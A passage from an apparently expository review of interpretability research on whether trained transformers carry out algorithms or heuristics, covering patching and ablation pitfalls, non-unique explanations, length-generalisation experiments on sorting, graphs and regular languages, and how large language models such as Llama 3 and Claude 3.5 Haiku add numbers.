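| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
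| $D$ | 0% | 99.8% |

Patching this position from a donor with a different $N$ or a different base never changed the answer. A different $N$ would have changed it if the output positions used the quotient from there, and a different base would have changed many answers if they used the power, so they take only $D$ itself from this position. When only $D$ differed, patching layer 1 alone gave the donor's answer in 68% of cases, ranging from 43% to 81% across the three models.

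The quotient might still have formed somewhere else in the prompt. To check, the researchers searched for a small set of attention routes that could do the task with all others blocked. The resulting circuits kept about 28% of the possible routes between positions and answered 93.4% of the questions correctly. In these circuits, $N$, $B$ and $D$ travel mostly separately and first meet at the output positions. Of the 18 routes that appeared in any model's circuit, 17 appeared in all three models' circuits.

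Darade and Thorat conclude that, at least on the route they tested, the model represents the formula's intermediate values without using them as the formula suggests. They did not work out what happens at the output positions, where the model could still compute the quotient or combine heuristics, so they do not claim that it never carries out the formula. They suggest that the unused quotient may be a by-product, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, and operations that serve the output may therefore produce related quantities elsewhere.

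The training set-up may have favoured this arrangement. The three fields appeared in all six possible orders, and a token can attend only to earlier tokens. When $D$ came first, its position could not contain the quotient because $N$ and $B$ came later. Combining the three values at the output works for every order. A model trained on a single order might have used the staged route.

### How interventions mislead

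An ablation can leave the answer unchanged because a later layer compensates for it. Normalisation alone can have this effect. It turns the sum of the contributions (3, −3) and (1, −1), which is (4, −4), into (1, −1). If a researcher deletes the larger contribution, three quarters of the signal is lost, but normalisation still produces (1, −1), so the next block receives the same input.

Backup components cause a similar problem. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) describes two parallel components that do redundant work, so each masks an intervention on the other. Schiffman's language models behaved this way on the indirect object task, where performance fell to near chance only after a second core was removed. Testing components jointly would expose the backup, but 20 components have more than a million subsets.

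Patching can also create activations that the model never produces. Suppose an entry $u$ in the toy adder's stream records the carry, but no later layer reads it. A later layer adds twice the value of another entry, $v$, to the tens digit, but $v$ is zero on every input. The model gets its carry from somewhere else. A researcher patches along the direction (1, 1) in these two entries, from 47 + 25, where $(u,v)$ is (1, 0), into 41 + 25, where it is (0, 0). The patch adds half of the difference in $u$ to each entry, giving (0.5, 0.5). The later layer then adds 1 to the tens digit, and the answer changes from 66 to 76, as it would if the model used $u$ as its carry.

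*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) summarises a dispute about such dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues had warned that patching could activate them and misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found by patching is still useful for predicting and controlling the model. That is a good defence if the goal is to steer a model, but it does not help decide whether the model runs an algorithm on ordinary inputs. Comparing the patched activations with those from many unpatched runs would reveal the problem in the toy adder, where $v$ is always zero without patching.

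A circuit may also hold only for the template used to find it. The digit models trained on six field orders, but the search for routes and the tests of the resulting circuits used only the order $N$, $B$, $D$. If $D$ comes first, later positions can read it before the output does, so the model could use different routes. All three models have nearly the same circuit, but all three searches used the same template, so this agreement does not show that the circuit holds for other orders.

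### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even if every intervention works as intended, more than one explanation may pass. Méloux and colleagues examined networks so small that they could list the candidates exhaustively. Their main example is a feed-forward network, not a transformer, with two hidden layers of three neurons. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as these two:

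$$(a \text{ or } b)\text{ and not }(a\text{ and }b),\qquad (a\text{ and not }b)\text{ or }(b\text{ and not }a)$$

They first looked for parts of the network that gave the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85. They then labelled each neuron in these parts with any logical operation consistent with its activations. This gave an average of 536 labellings per part and more than 45,000 explanations in all. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate values when swapped. Both algorithms passed with perfect accuracy, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network in total.

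Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four operations.

Apart from the small amount of noise used in these experiments, XOR has only four inputs, so the tests had little chance of ruling anything out. An eight-node connectivity model, by comparison, can receive 268 million different graphs. But more varied data may not be enough, since Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

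Whether a network runs an algorithm or a heuristic is in doubt only if an explanation of each kind survives testing, which means that the two agree on every input tested. All the surviving explanations of the XOR network give the right answer on all four inputs, so the uncertainty is about which algorithm the network runs and where.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, present a more fundamental difficulty. A swap needs a map from the model's activations to the algorithm's intermediate values. Because these values rarely sit in single neurons, researchers train an invertible function $\phi$ that rearranges the activations $h$ so that one block of entries stands for one value. They swap that block and convert the result back:

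$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)\ \text{with one block taken from}\ \phi(h_{\text{donor}})\big)$$

Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some $\phi$ gives a perfect score. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, in every layer, each answer can be reached from some activation. The map can then work as a lookup table, with the algorithm in the map instead of the network. It identifies both inputs from their activations, computes the algorithm's answer after the swap, and returns an activation that makes the network give that answer.

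Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. In the Pythia language models, they tested a simple procedure that chooses the answer to the indirect object task from the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps reached perfect or nearly perfect swap accuracy on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model they tested began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a flexible map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage of training.

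However, training does not always find the map. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, an algorithm that only copies its first input scored about 50%, even with a flexible map. When the researchers reduced the map's training data from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the algorithm scored over 99% on those 1,000. We would expect this if the map stores individual cases and has limited room for them.

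### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

One reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, so that the map cannot do the computation itself. In the largest Pythia model, the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress on the task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives a philosophical reason for some such restriction. It adopts a definition under which a valid explanation must refer to real entities within the model, and a value that exists only because the map calculates it would seem to fail that requirement.

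A linear restriction can also distinguish explanations that swaps alone cannot. Palumbo and colleagues discuss two explanations: the model stores $x$, or it stores $1/x$. Swapping one value also swaps the other, so both explanations pass every swap test. But no linear map can turn $x$ into $1/x$ for more than two positive values, because a straight line meets that curve at most twice.

Using a linear map still assumes that the model stores information linearly, so the map can miss a value stored in a non-linear way. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also give false positives by linking causally unrelated features that together imitate the hypothesised value. With the more flexible of the maps it tests, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Sutter and colleagues also found cases where a linear map scored higher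 on the task than the model itself, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

A second reply is to test the map on inputs it could not have memorised. The indirect object experiments tested the map on new sentences, but the names in them also appeared in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even a complex map failed on the untrained network. On the trained network, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear one did reasonably well. This is good evidence against the lookup explanation for the trained network, though only for new names in familiar kinds of sentence.

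### Checking every step of an explanation

Swap accuracy looks only at final answers. Palumbo and colleagues propose that an explanation should also reproduce the values in between, and that its steps should still work when joined together. They divide the network into stages and the proposed program into matching steps. One function, $\alpha$, translates activations into the program's values, and another, $\gamma$, translates them back. Four axioms then follow from two choices, whether to test one step or all steps so far, and whether to compare intermediate values or final answers:

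| | Intermediate values agree | Final answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| One step | component equivalence | component replaceability |
| All steps so far | prefix equivalence | prefix replaceability |

For example, prefix equivalence requires that

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(\text{network up to stage } i) = \text{program up to step } i\big]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error rate over the chosen distribution of inputs. The second row of the table contains the composition axioms, and the first row does not make them redundant. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every step looks accurate by itself, but the whole program can be wrong on half of the inputs.

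Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer for 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as ($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$), and the task is to decide whether setting each variable to true or false can satisfy all of them. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

They concluded that the first layer parses the text into clauses. The formula has five variables, so there are 32 possible assignments of true and false. In the second layer, 34 neurons check the formula under different assignments, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. Trying all 32 assignments is an algorithm for formulas of this size, although the model's errors show that it carries out the algorithm imperfectly.

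They described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, a neuron is active if any assignment on its own list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to switch a neuron off. The table gives the error rates, which are upper confidence bounds:

| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted neuron states differ from the network's | 30.9% | 18.2% |
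| Final answer changes when the program replaces everything up to the neurons | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple lists would score better on a test of final answers alone, although they describe what the neurons do less accurately. The errors in the first row are also less severe than they appear, because a single wrong neuron among the 34 counts as a mismatch. If errors were independent across neurons, the 18.2% mismatch rate would correspond to an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron.

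The low error rates in the second row depend on how $\gamma$ converts the program's values back into activations. It sets every active neuron to 2, although any activation above 0.5 counts as active. Without this amplification, the final answer changed on 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple lists. The test succeeds partly because the inserted values are so large, so the axioms do not remove the problem of unnatural activations.

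Palumbo and colleagues also rechecked the rotation procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found for modular addition. The original study had tested individual steps but not their composition. The procedure passed all four axioms with no errors on the test data when sets of intermediate cosines and sines counted as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When the researchers rounded these values to one decimal place and required them to match, the second step failed on essentially every input. Researchers who apply these axioms should therefore report how closely the intermediate values have to match, along with the task, the algorithm and the range of inputs.

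## Testing on inputs unlike the training data

Researchers usually run swaps and ablations on inputs that resemble the training data. A heuristic that is always right on such inputs can pass these tests. An out-of-distribution test can expose such a heuristic without access to the model's activations, but the result depends heavily on the choice of inputs and the scoring.

### Building and scoring a test

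Larger inputs can make a heuristic more accurate, so they don't always make a test harder. At the edge probability of 0.08 that Ye and colleagues used for their 20-node random graphs, a graph with 200 nodes has about 16 neighbours per node and is almost always connected. A model that called every pair of nodes connected would then score nearly 100%. It is better to run the written-down rules on many kinds of graph and keep the kinds on which the rules disagree.

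A model that relies on the degree rule should miss true connections in graphs made of two chains and add false ones in graphs made of two cliques, so the two kinds of graph make a good pair of tests.

It also helps to test a control graph, such as a clique of ten nodes beside ten isolated nodes. This graph looks nothing like a sparse random graph, but the degree rule and the algorithm give the same answer for every pair of nodes. If a model fails on it too, the cause may be the graph's unfamiliar appearance rather than the degree rule.

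Ye and colleagues count a graph as correct only if the model is right about every pair of nodes. If $M$ is the model's table of yes-or-no answers and $R$ the correct one, the score is

$$\text{exact match}=\text{average over graphs of }\prod_{i,j}\mathbf{1}\{M_{ij}=R_{ij}\}$$

where each factor is 1 for a correct pair and 0 for a wrong one. Scoring pairs separately can hide a complete failure. On two cliques of ten nodes, a model that connects everything is right about 90 of the 190 pairs, or 47%, and a model that connects nothing is right about 53%. Neither model gets a single graph right.

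Whole-output scores fall as outputs get longer, even when accuracy at each position stays the same. If a model gets 99.9% of positions right at every length and its errors are independent, it gets 98% of 16-position outputs entirely right but only 77% of 256-position outputs. Reporting per-position accuracy alongside the whole-output score shows whether the model got worse at individual positions or only had more of them to get right.

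### A billion random graphs

Ye and colleagues trained their baseline model, an ordinary two-layer transformer, on a billion random graphs, using each graph once. There are more than $10^{57}$ possible graphs with 20 nodes, so stored answers could not have helped much on new ones. The model's exact-match score was almost perfect on held-out random graphs but close to zero on graphs made of two chains or two cliques of ten nodes each. Ye and colleagues searched extensively over training settings and tried more layers, but every model failed to generalise.

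Held-out data was very unlikely to reveal this because, at the training edge probability, only about three graphs in a billion consist of two ten-node chains, and graphs made of two ten-node cliques practically never occur.

Insufficient depth does not explain the failure, since both kinds of graph are within the capacity of two layers. The same architecture also generalises to both kinds when trained only on graphs within that capacity.

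The two test sets are less varied than they may appear. All graphs made of two ten-node chains are the same graph with different numbering, and the trained model was almost symmetric under renumbering. It should get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, so a score near zero is effectively one failure repeated many times. The score also doesn't show which pairs the model got wrong. To attribute the failures to the degree rule, one would need to check that the model misses connections in the chain graphs and adds false ones in the clique graphs.

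### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

The connectivity tests start from an algorithm and a heuristic that the researchers had already written down. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) instead discovered two competing procedures in trained models. The models received 16 different whole numbers in random order, drawn from 1 to 256 in the main experiments, and had to output them one at a time from smallest to largest. They had two layers with one attention head each and no position encoding, though a single layer is enough for this task in principle.

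After training, the models sorted random sequences of 16 numbers perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention block. Some models still sorted perfectly, while the others almost never sorted a whole sequence correctly. The researchers call the first group single-stage and the second group two-stage. All the models had trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. On longer inputs, up to all 256 numbers, only the two-stage models remained almost perfect.

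The explanation starts with the gaps between neighbouring numbers in sorted order. For $K$ numbers drawn from 1 to $N$, the average gap is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. With $N = 256$, this is about 15 for 16 numbers and exactly 1 for all 256. The chance that a number's immediate successor is also in the input rises from 6% at length 16 to 50% at length 128.

Small gaps are hard for single-stage models because their attention is less precise. At the training length, an average of 3.6 numbers received more than 4% of the attention in single-stage models, compared with 1.5 in either layer of the two-stage models. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the rest of a single-stage model selects among these candidates. At eight times the training length, the average number of candidates rose to 8.7, compared with 3.1 in the first layer of two-stage models.

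If small gaps are the problem, single-stage models should also fail on short inputs with small gaps, and they do. Single-stage models could not sort 16 consecutive integers given in random order, such as the numbers from 101 to 116, but two-stage models could. Only about one random input in $4\times10^{22}$ consists of consecutive integers, so the roughly 250 million training inputs almost certainly included none. This is cleaner evidence than the length test because only the gaps are unusual.

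A model can get most positions right and still sort few sequences completely. Single-stage models trained on 32 numbers got 89% of positions right on 32 consecutive integers. If errors were independent, these models would sort only about 3% of such sequences completely. The published length curves also measure accuracy per position, so a model that is "almost perfect" at 256 numbers could still make errors in a noticeable share of sequences.

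### How the two-stage models divide the work

In two-stage models, the first attention block mainly handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. Without the second block, most of these models could no longer sort whole sequences, but they still found the next number every time when it was only one higher. A minority lost accuracy even at a gap of one, so the roles of the two blocks vary between models.

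A more direct intervention gave similar results. In 23 two-stage models, the researchers forced one block to attend to a wrong number and checked whether the model then output that number. For the first block, they changed only its direct path to the output, not its effect on the second block. At a gap of one, how often redirecting the first block worked varied widely between models. At a gap of 20, redirecting the second block almost always worked, while redirecting the first almost never did.

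At medium gaps, the first block may also help the second by narrowing its search. When the researchers forced the first block to attend to a higher number, the second usually attended most to a number between the current one and that target, as expected if the first block supplies an upper limit. But this pattern broke down when the target was very close to the current number, as it usually is in long inputs, so this narrowing cannot explain success on the longest inputs.

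The removal test predicts generalisation in the main set-up, but it needs rechecking whenever the architecture or training length changes, because using the second layer does not always indicate a better procedure. Models with two heads per layer generalised even when they were single-stage, as did models with one layer and two heads. No two-stage model trained on fewer than 16 numbers generalised perfectly.

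### The opposite result for finding a minimum

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to output only the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Some models again used the second attention block and others did not, but this time the single-stage models did better on longer inputs.

The two-stage models made errors when many numbers were close to the minimum. This is rare at length 16, where neighbouring values are roughly 240 apart, but more common at length 256, where they are only about 16 apart. Single-stage models made fewer of these errors but more errors on repeated numbers.

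Gatmiry and colleagues suggest a reason for the trouble with repeats. Let the minimum have an attention score of $a_1$, and let each of $n$ copies of the second-smallest number have a score of $a_2$. The minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if

$$e^{a_1}>n\,e^{a_2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a_1-a_2>\log n$$

Ten copies of the second-smallest number therefore require a margin of 2.3. Random inputs rarely contain that many copies, even when they are much longer than the training inputs, so a length test is unlikely to expose this weakness.

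Another task was to reach a given total by repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second block tended to generalise better, but the relationship was weaker and many models fell between the two types.

Both kinds of sorting model were perfectly accurate at the training length, so accuracy at that length could not distinguish them. The simpler solution generalised better for finding the minimum, as researchers often expect, but not for sorting. In both tasks, the better model was the one whose errors fell on inputs that stay rare as length increases.

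The single-stage sorter is a heuristic by the usual definition, because it depends on numbers in short random inputs usually being far apart and fails when they are close together. Unlike the degree rule, it uses the right criterion, which is to pick the next larger number, and fails only because it applies that criterion too imprecisely.

### Predicting length generalisation from counting programs

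The task also affects whether a transformer is likely to extend a procedure to longer inputs. The best-developed theory of this uses C-RASP, a relative of RASP. C-RASP programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, compare the counts, and can use the results as conditions for further counts. The rule for nested brackets that Huang and colleagues recovered by decompilation is of this kind.

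Some easy tasks, such as deciding whether a string has an even number of a's or whether its last symbol is a b, have no C-RASP program. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier theory guarantees length generalisation for tasks with a C-RASP program, and that earlier experiments suggest transformers fail on tasks without one. The paper adds a test that decides whether such a program exists for any regular language, meaning a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise.

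The test is an attempt to rebuild the machine from counters. For strings that repeat ab, one counter adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b, so it alternates between 1 and 0 in a valid string. A second counter records violations, because a string that breaks the pattern can't become valid again. A third separates the empty string from ab, since both give the same values on the other two counters.

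In general, the procedure repeatedly searches for another counter that stays within fixed limits and distinguishes states that the existing counters do not. The language has a C-RASP program if the counters eventually determine the state, and has none if the useful counters run out first. The running time is polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, a table of the different effects that strings can have on the machine.

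Two similar languages illustrate the difference. Strings in one consist of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and strings in the other consist of ab and aabb. Yang and colleagues found that transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols differed sharply between the two languages on longer strings. In both languages, the number of a's minus the number of b's leaves two states confused:

| Blocks | States with the same difference | A further counter | Result |
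|---|---|---|---|
| ab, bbaa | after b and after bba (−1) | steps from 0 to −1, minus steps from −1 to −2 | 1 after b, 0 after bba |
| ab, aabb | after a and after aab (1) | steps from 0 to 1, minus steps from 1 to 2 | grows with every ab block |

Only the language with bbaa has a counting program. In that language, every block that steps down to −1 also steps down to −2, so the further counter returns to zero after each block. In the language with aabb, an ab block steps up to 1 but never to 2, so the counter's value depends on how many ab blocks came before and does not determine the position within the current block.

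Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on 125 regular languages. They trained transformers to output the machine's state after each symbol on strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. They removed position encodings and inserted a separator between symbols so that the model could not determine the state from the latest symbol alone. Accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond the training length on languages with a C-RASP program, but collapsed soon after length 50 on the others. Training on ten times as much data did not change this pattern.

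Among the settings that were perfect at training lengths, they chose the one that did best on the longest strings, and they reported its best run in the main results. This selection favoured success, so the failures on languages without a program are strong evidence. Averages over five runs also showed failure on these languages. For languages with a program, the main results show only that some training run generalises, not that a typical run does.

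The results also conflict with earlier work by Li and Cotterell, who concluded that transformers generalise only on a narrower class of languages. Yang and colleagues point out that Li and Cotterell tested just three of the languages on which the two accounts differ, and used a different training task. It is still an open question whether models with position encodings generalise on a different set of languages.

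### State tracking at twice the training length

C-RASP cannot express any computation in which a finite set of operations can always be undone, such as adding numbers modulo $m$ or rearranging objects. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers on such tasks and compared them with recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and store all their information about the past in a single hidden state. They use "induction bias" to mean the tendency of recurrent networks to learn one update and repeat it, like the induction step in a proof.

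The models added sequences of up to 5, 10, 20 or 30 numbers modulo values between 2 and 100. The researchers then tested them on sequences twice as long as the longest in training. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the results were:

| What the model learned to output | Transformers | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Final total only | about 0 | from 0 to 1, depending on the setting |
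| All running totals, after the whole input | about 0 | mostly 0, at best 0.18 |
| A running total beside each number | about 0 | 1.00 in most settings |

Many of the transformers' zero scores are uninformative because the models had not learned the task even at the training lengths. This was true in most settings where they gave only a final total. But when transformers wrote out running totals after the input, 1,700 examples were enough for them to learn addition modulo 5 on up to 20 numbers, and they still scored about zero on 40 numbers.

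Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured whether learning one length helps with another. Let $N_n$ be the number of examples needed to learn length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ the number needed to learn all lengths up to $L$ together. The sharing factor is

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L}N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

A factor well above 1 means the lengths share a mechanism. Transformers that wrote running totals after the input had a factor of 0.28, so one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as training a separate model for each length did in total. The factor was high in the same combinations of model and format that generalised to longer sequences. These results suggest that the transformers learned a separate solution for each length, but the evidence is indirect because the factor measures how much data a model needs, not the computation inside it.

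### Other reasons for failing on longer inputs

Position encoding could also explain the transformers' scores at twice the training length. The GPT-2 design normally learns a separate vector for each position. Training then never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the training length, and these untrained vectors could disrupt a correct procedure.

Gatmiry and colleagues left out position encodings for this reason and claim that length generalisation requires leaving them out. That claim is too strong, since Huang and colleagues decompiled models that had learned position vectors and still handled inputs up to three times the training length. Ebrahimi and colleagues found similarly low sharing in transformers with rotary encodings, which represent position by rotating queries and keys. They don't report scores for these models at twice the training length, so position encoding remains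 a possible cause.

Depth is less likely to be the cause here than on connectivity, where two layers cannot handle chains of more than ten nodes. Six layers can combine 64 items with the associative procedure, and the longest test sequences had 60. Writing out running totals requires even less depth, because each new total depends only on the previous total and one more number.

The output format can also cause a model to fail. Recurrent networks extended modular addition to longer sequences when they wrote each running total beside its number, but not when they had to write all the totals after the input. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the failure to the networks' limited memory for earlier numbers. A researcher who had tried only the harder format might have concluded that these networks cannot learn a reusable update.

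### Heuristics that also work on longer inputs

Success at greater lengths can be misleading too, as the two-stage sorters show. Gatmiry and colleagues built inputs with one large gap in their values, so the model had to jump from a number to a much higher one. Every model, single-stage or two-stage, handled gaps up to some size and failed abruptly beyond it. Two-stage models usually handled larger gaps, and models trained on longer inputs failed at smaller gaps.

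The length test cannot reveal this weakness, because large gaps become rarer as inputs grow. For example, a 16-number input made up of 1 to 8 and 249 to 256 has a gap of 241, while an input of all 256 numbers has only gaps of one. A two-stage model can therefore be almost perfect at 16 times the training length and still fail on some inputs of the length it trained on.

So under a strict definition, the two-stage procedure is not an algorithm for sorting every list of 16 numbers from 1 to 256. It could count as one for lists whose gaps stay below the size at which the model fails, and any conclusion about the model should state that limit. To find such a limit, researchers need to vary each property the procedure might depend on, such as gap size or the number of repeats, while keeping the list length fixed.

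## What large language models do when they add

The models in the sorting, connectivity and state-tracking experiments each learned one task from data made for that task. A general language model learns arithmetic from whatever sums occur in its training text, and nobody designed it to keep channels separate. Its correct answers could come from stored sums, column addition or several partial rules that together narrow the answer to one number.

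In all the language model studies below, the model reads a prompt such as "226-68=" and has to produce the answer as its next token, without writing out any working or using a calculator. The results therefore don't show how a current assistant adds when it reasons in writing or runs code. The models are also old. GPT-J is from 2021, Pythia from 2023, and Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024.

### From a whole model to 200 neurons per layer

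Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia and two sizes of Llama 3. Their main results are for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, which represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. Each prompt contained two numbers between 0 and 300 and one of the four basic arithmetic operations. They analyzed the circuit using only prompts the model answered correctly.

They first patched one component at a time. For 226 − 68, with the answer $r=158$, the donor might be 21 + 17, with the answer $r'=38$. If $P$ is the model's probability for an answer before the patch and $P^*$ the probability after it, the component's effect is

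$$E=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r')-P(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)-P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

A patch has a large effect if it makes the donor's answer more likely or the original answer less likely. Few attention heads had a large effect. Six were enough for each of addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three of the heads are used in all four operations, and each copies one item (the first number, the operation or the second number) to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in the second half of the model then produce the answer. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

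Nikankin and colleagues report that this circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. That figure compares the right answer's score with the highest score of any answer, averaged over prompts, and would be 1 if the right answer always came first. An average of 0.96 means that a wrong answer came first on some prompts, but it doesn't show how many, so it can't be read as the share of prompts answered correctly.

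In the later feed-forward blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation with the other neurons fixed at their average activations. That leaves 3,200 neurons to explain per operation.

### Ranges, remainders and digit patterns

To find out what these neurons respond to, the researchers plotted each one's activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed stripes, bands or grids that a person could describe as a simple rule:

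| Type of rule | Example of when the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | the first number is even |
| Digit pattern | a number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equal numbers | both numbers are the same |
| Several results (division only) | the result is 4, 5 or 7 |

A neuron's output weights determine which answers it makes more likely. Neurons that respond to a property of the result usually make answers with that property more likely. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead.

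For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. This still leaves 31 candidates. Suppose three other neurons favour results that are even, that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3:

| Rule added | Numbers that satisfy all rules so far |
|---|---|
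| Between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| Even | 16 numbers |
| Remainder 3 after division by 5 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Remainder 2 after division by 3 | 158 |

The model adds up scores rather than eliminating candidates, so 168 and 178 also score well, but only 158 gets support from all four neurons. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

They matched neurons to rules automatically. If a rule covers $k$ prompts, they took the $k$ prompts on which the neuron contributed most and required at least 60% of them to fit the rule. For each operation, 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule. The test is stricter for some rules than for others. About 9% of the subtraction prompts have results between 150 and 180, so a 60% match is far above chance for that rule. But about half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron with only a mild preference for even first numbers would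 pass.

Two ablation experiments tested whether the rules matter. The first switched off all the neurons that matched one rule. On prompts that fit the rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. The second switched off neurons whose rules fit a given prompt. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

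These results show that the neurons matter on the prompts their rules describe, but not that the neurons are unrelated to one another. A model that computed the exact result by an algorithm and then used range and remainder neurons to select the matching token would respond to both ablations in much the same way.

The model's errors should offer better evidence, since a bag of heuristics ought to fail on prompts its rules don't cover. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct with 50 incorrect answers. They expected to find fewer matching neurons on the incorrectly answered prompts, but found more on average. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on those prompts. This difference is consistent with their account but too small to predict individual errors. By contrast, Gao and colleagues could use their bracket circuit to construct lists that the full model would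 close wrongly.

Pythia's developers published snapshots of the model from throughout its training, so the researchers could also check when the heuristics appeared. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. The final heuristic neurons developed gradually, and at each snapshot the ones already in place accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution of all heuristic neurons. But the earliest snapshot they examined, at step 23,000 of 143,000, was also the first at which Pythia did arithmetic well. A different mechanism could have appeared and disappeared before then.

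### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They studied features in a second network, trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks, rather than the model's own neurons. The second network has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token, so a person can inspect the ones involved in a sum. The trace is incomplete because the network's reconstruction has an average error of about 22%.

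The trace contains several parallel paths. On the least precise path, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to a feature for sums near 92. On another path, the last digits 6 and 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The paths join near the end of the model, which outputs 95.

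The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a table of single-digit sums. There is a mathematical reason for such an intermediate step. Before its threshold, a neuron's response to two digits that arrive separately is a sum of two parts, $f(x,y)=g(x)+h(y)$, so

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

If the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the neuron must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no neuron that reads the separate digits directly can be active for exactly the pairs that sum to 5.

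Interventions supported the division into paths. When the researchers reversed the signal for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which is still about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the signal for the 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the effect on the last digit isn't fully predictable. Reversing the rough-size features on the inputs left the last-digit path mostly intact.

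The model also uses the same table entry outside written sums. The entry was active when the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal in a list of references. The correct year is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is strong evidence for a reusable component, because the replacement produced the specific wrong answer expected from 9 + 9 in text that looks nothing like "36+59=".

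### When two partial answers make an exact one

Neither path computes the full sum or needs a carry, but together they can give the exact answer. Let $s$ be the true sum and $e$ the rough estimate. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so if $|e-s|<5$, the number closest to $e$ with the right last digit is always $s$. For 36 + 59, the estimate of 92 is three away from 95 and seven away from 85, so the method gives 95. With an estimate of 89, it would wrongly give 85.

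Whether this is an algorithm depends on the precision of the estimate. Suppose the rough path rounds both numbers before adding them:

| Sum | Last digit | Estimate from tens | Answer | Estimate from fives | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 + 42 | 3 | 30 + 40 = 70 | 73 | 30 + 40 = 70 | 73 |
| 36 + 59 | 5 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 95 or 105 | 35 + 60 = 95 | 95 |
| 36 + 58 | 4 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 104 | 35 + 60 = 95 | 94 |

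Rounding to the nearest five changes each number by at most two, so the estimate is off by at most four and the answer is right for every sum. Rounding to the nearest ten can change each number by up to five. For numbers from 0 to 99, it gives the right answer for 69% of sums, gives a wrong answer for 21% and leaves a tie for 10%. Both versions have the same two channels, but the first is an algorithm and the second is a heuristic. The trace of 36 + 59 can't show which one Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles, since that depends on the estimate's largest error over all sums.

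### Numbers on a helix
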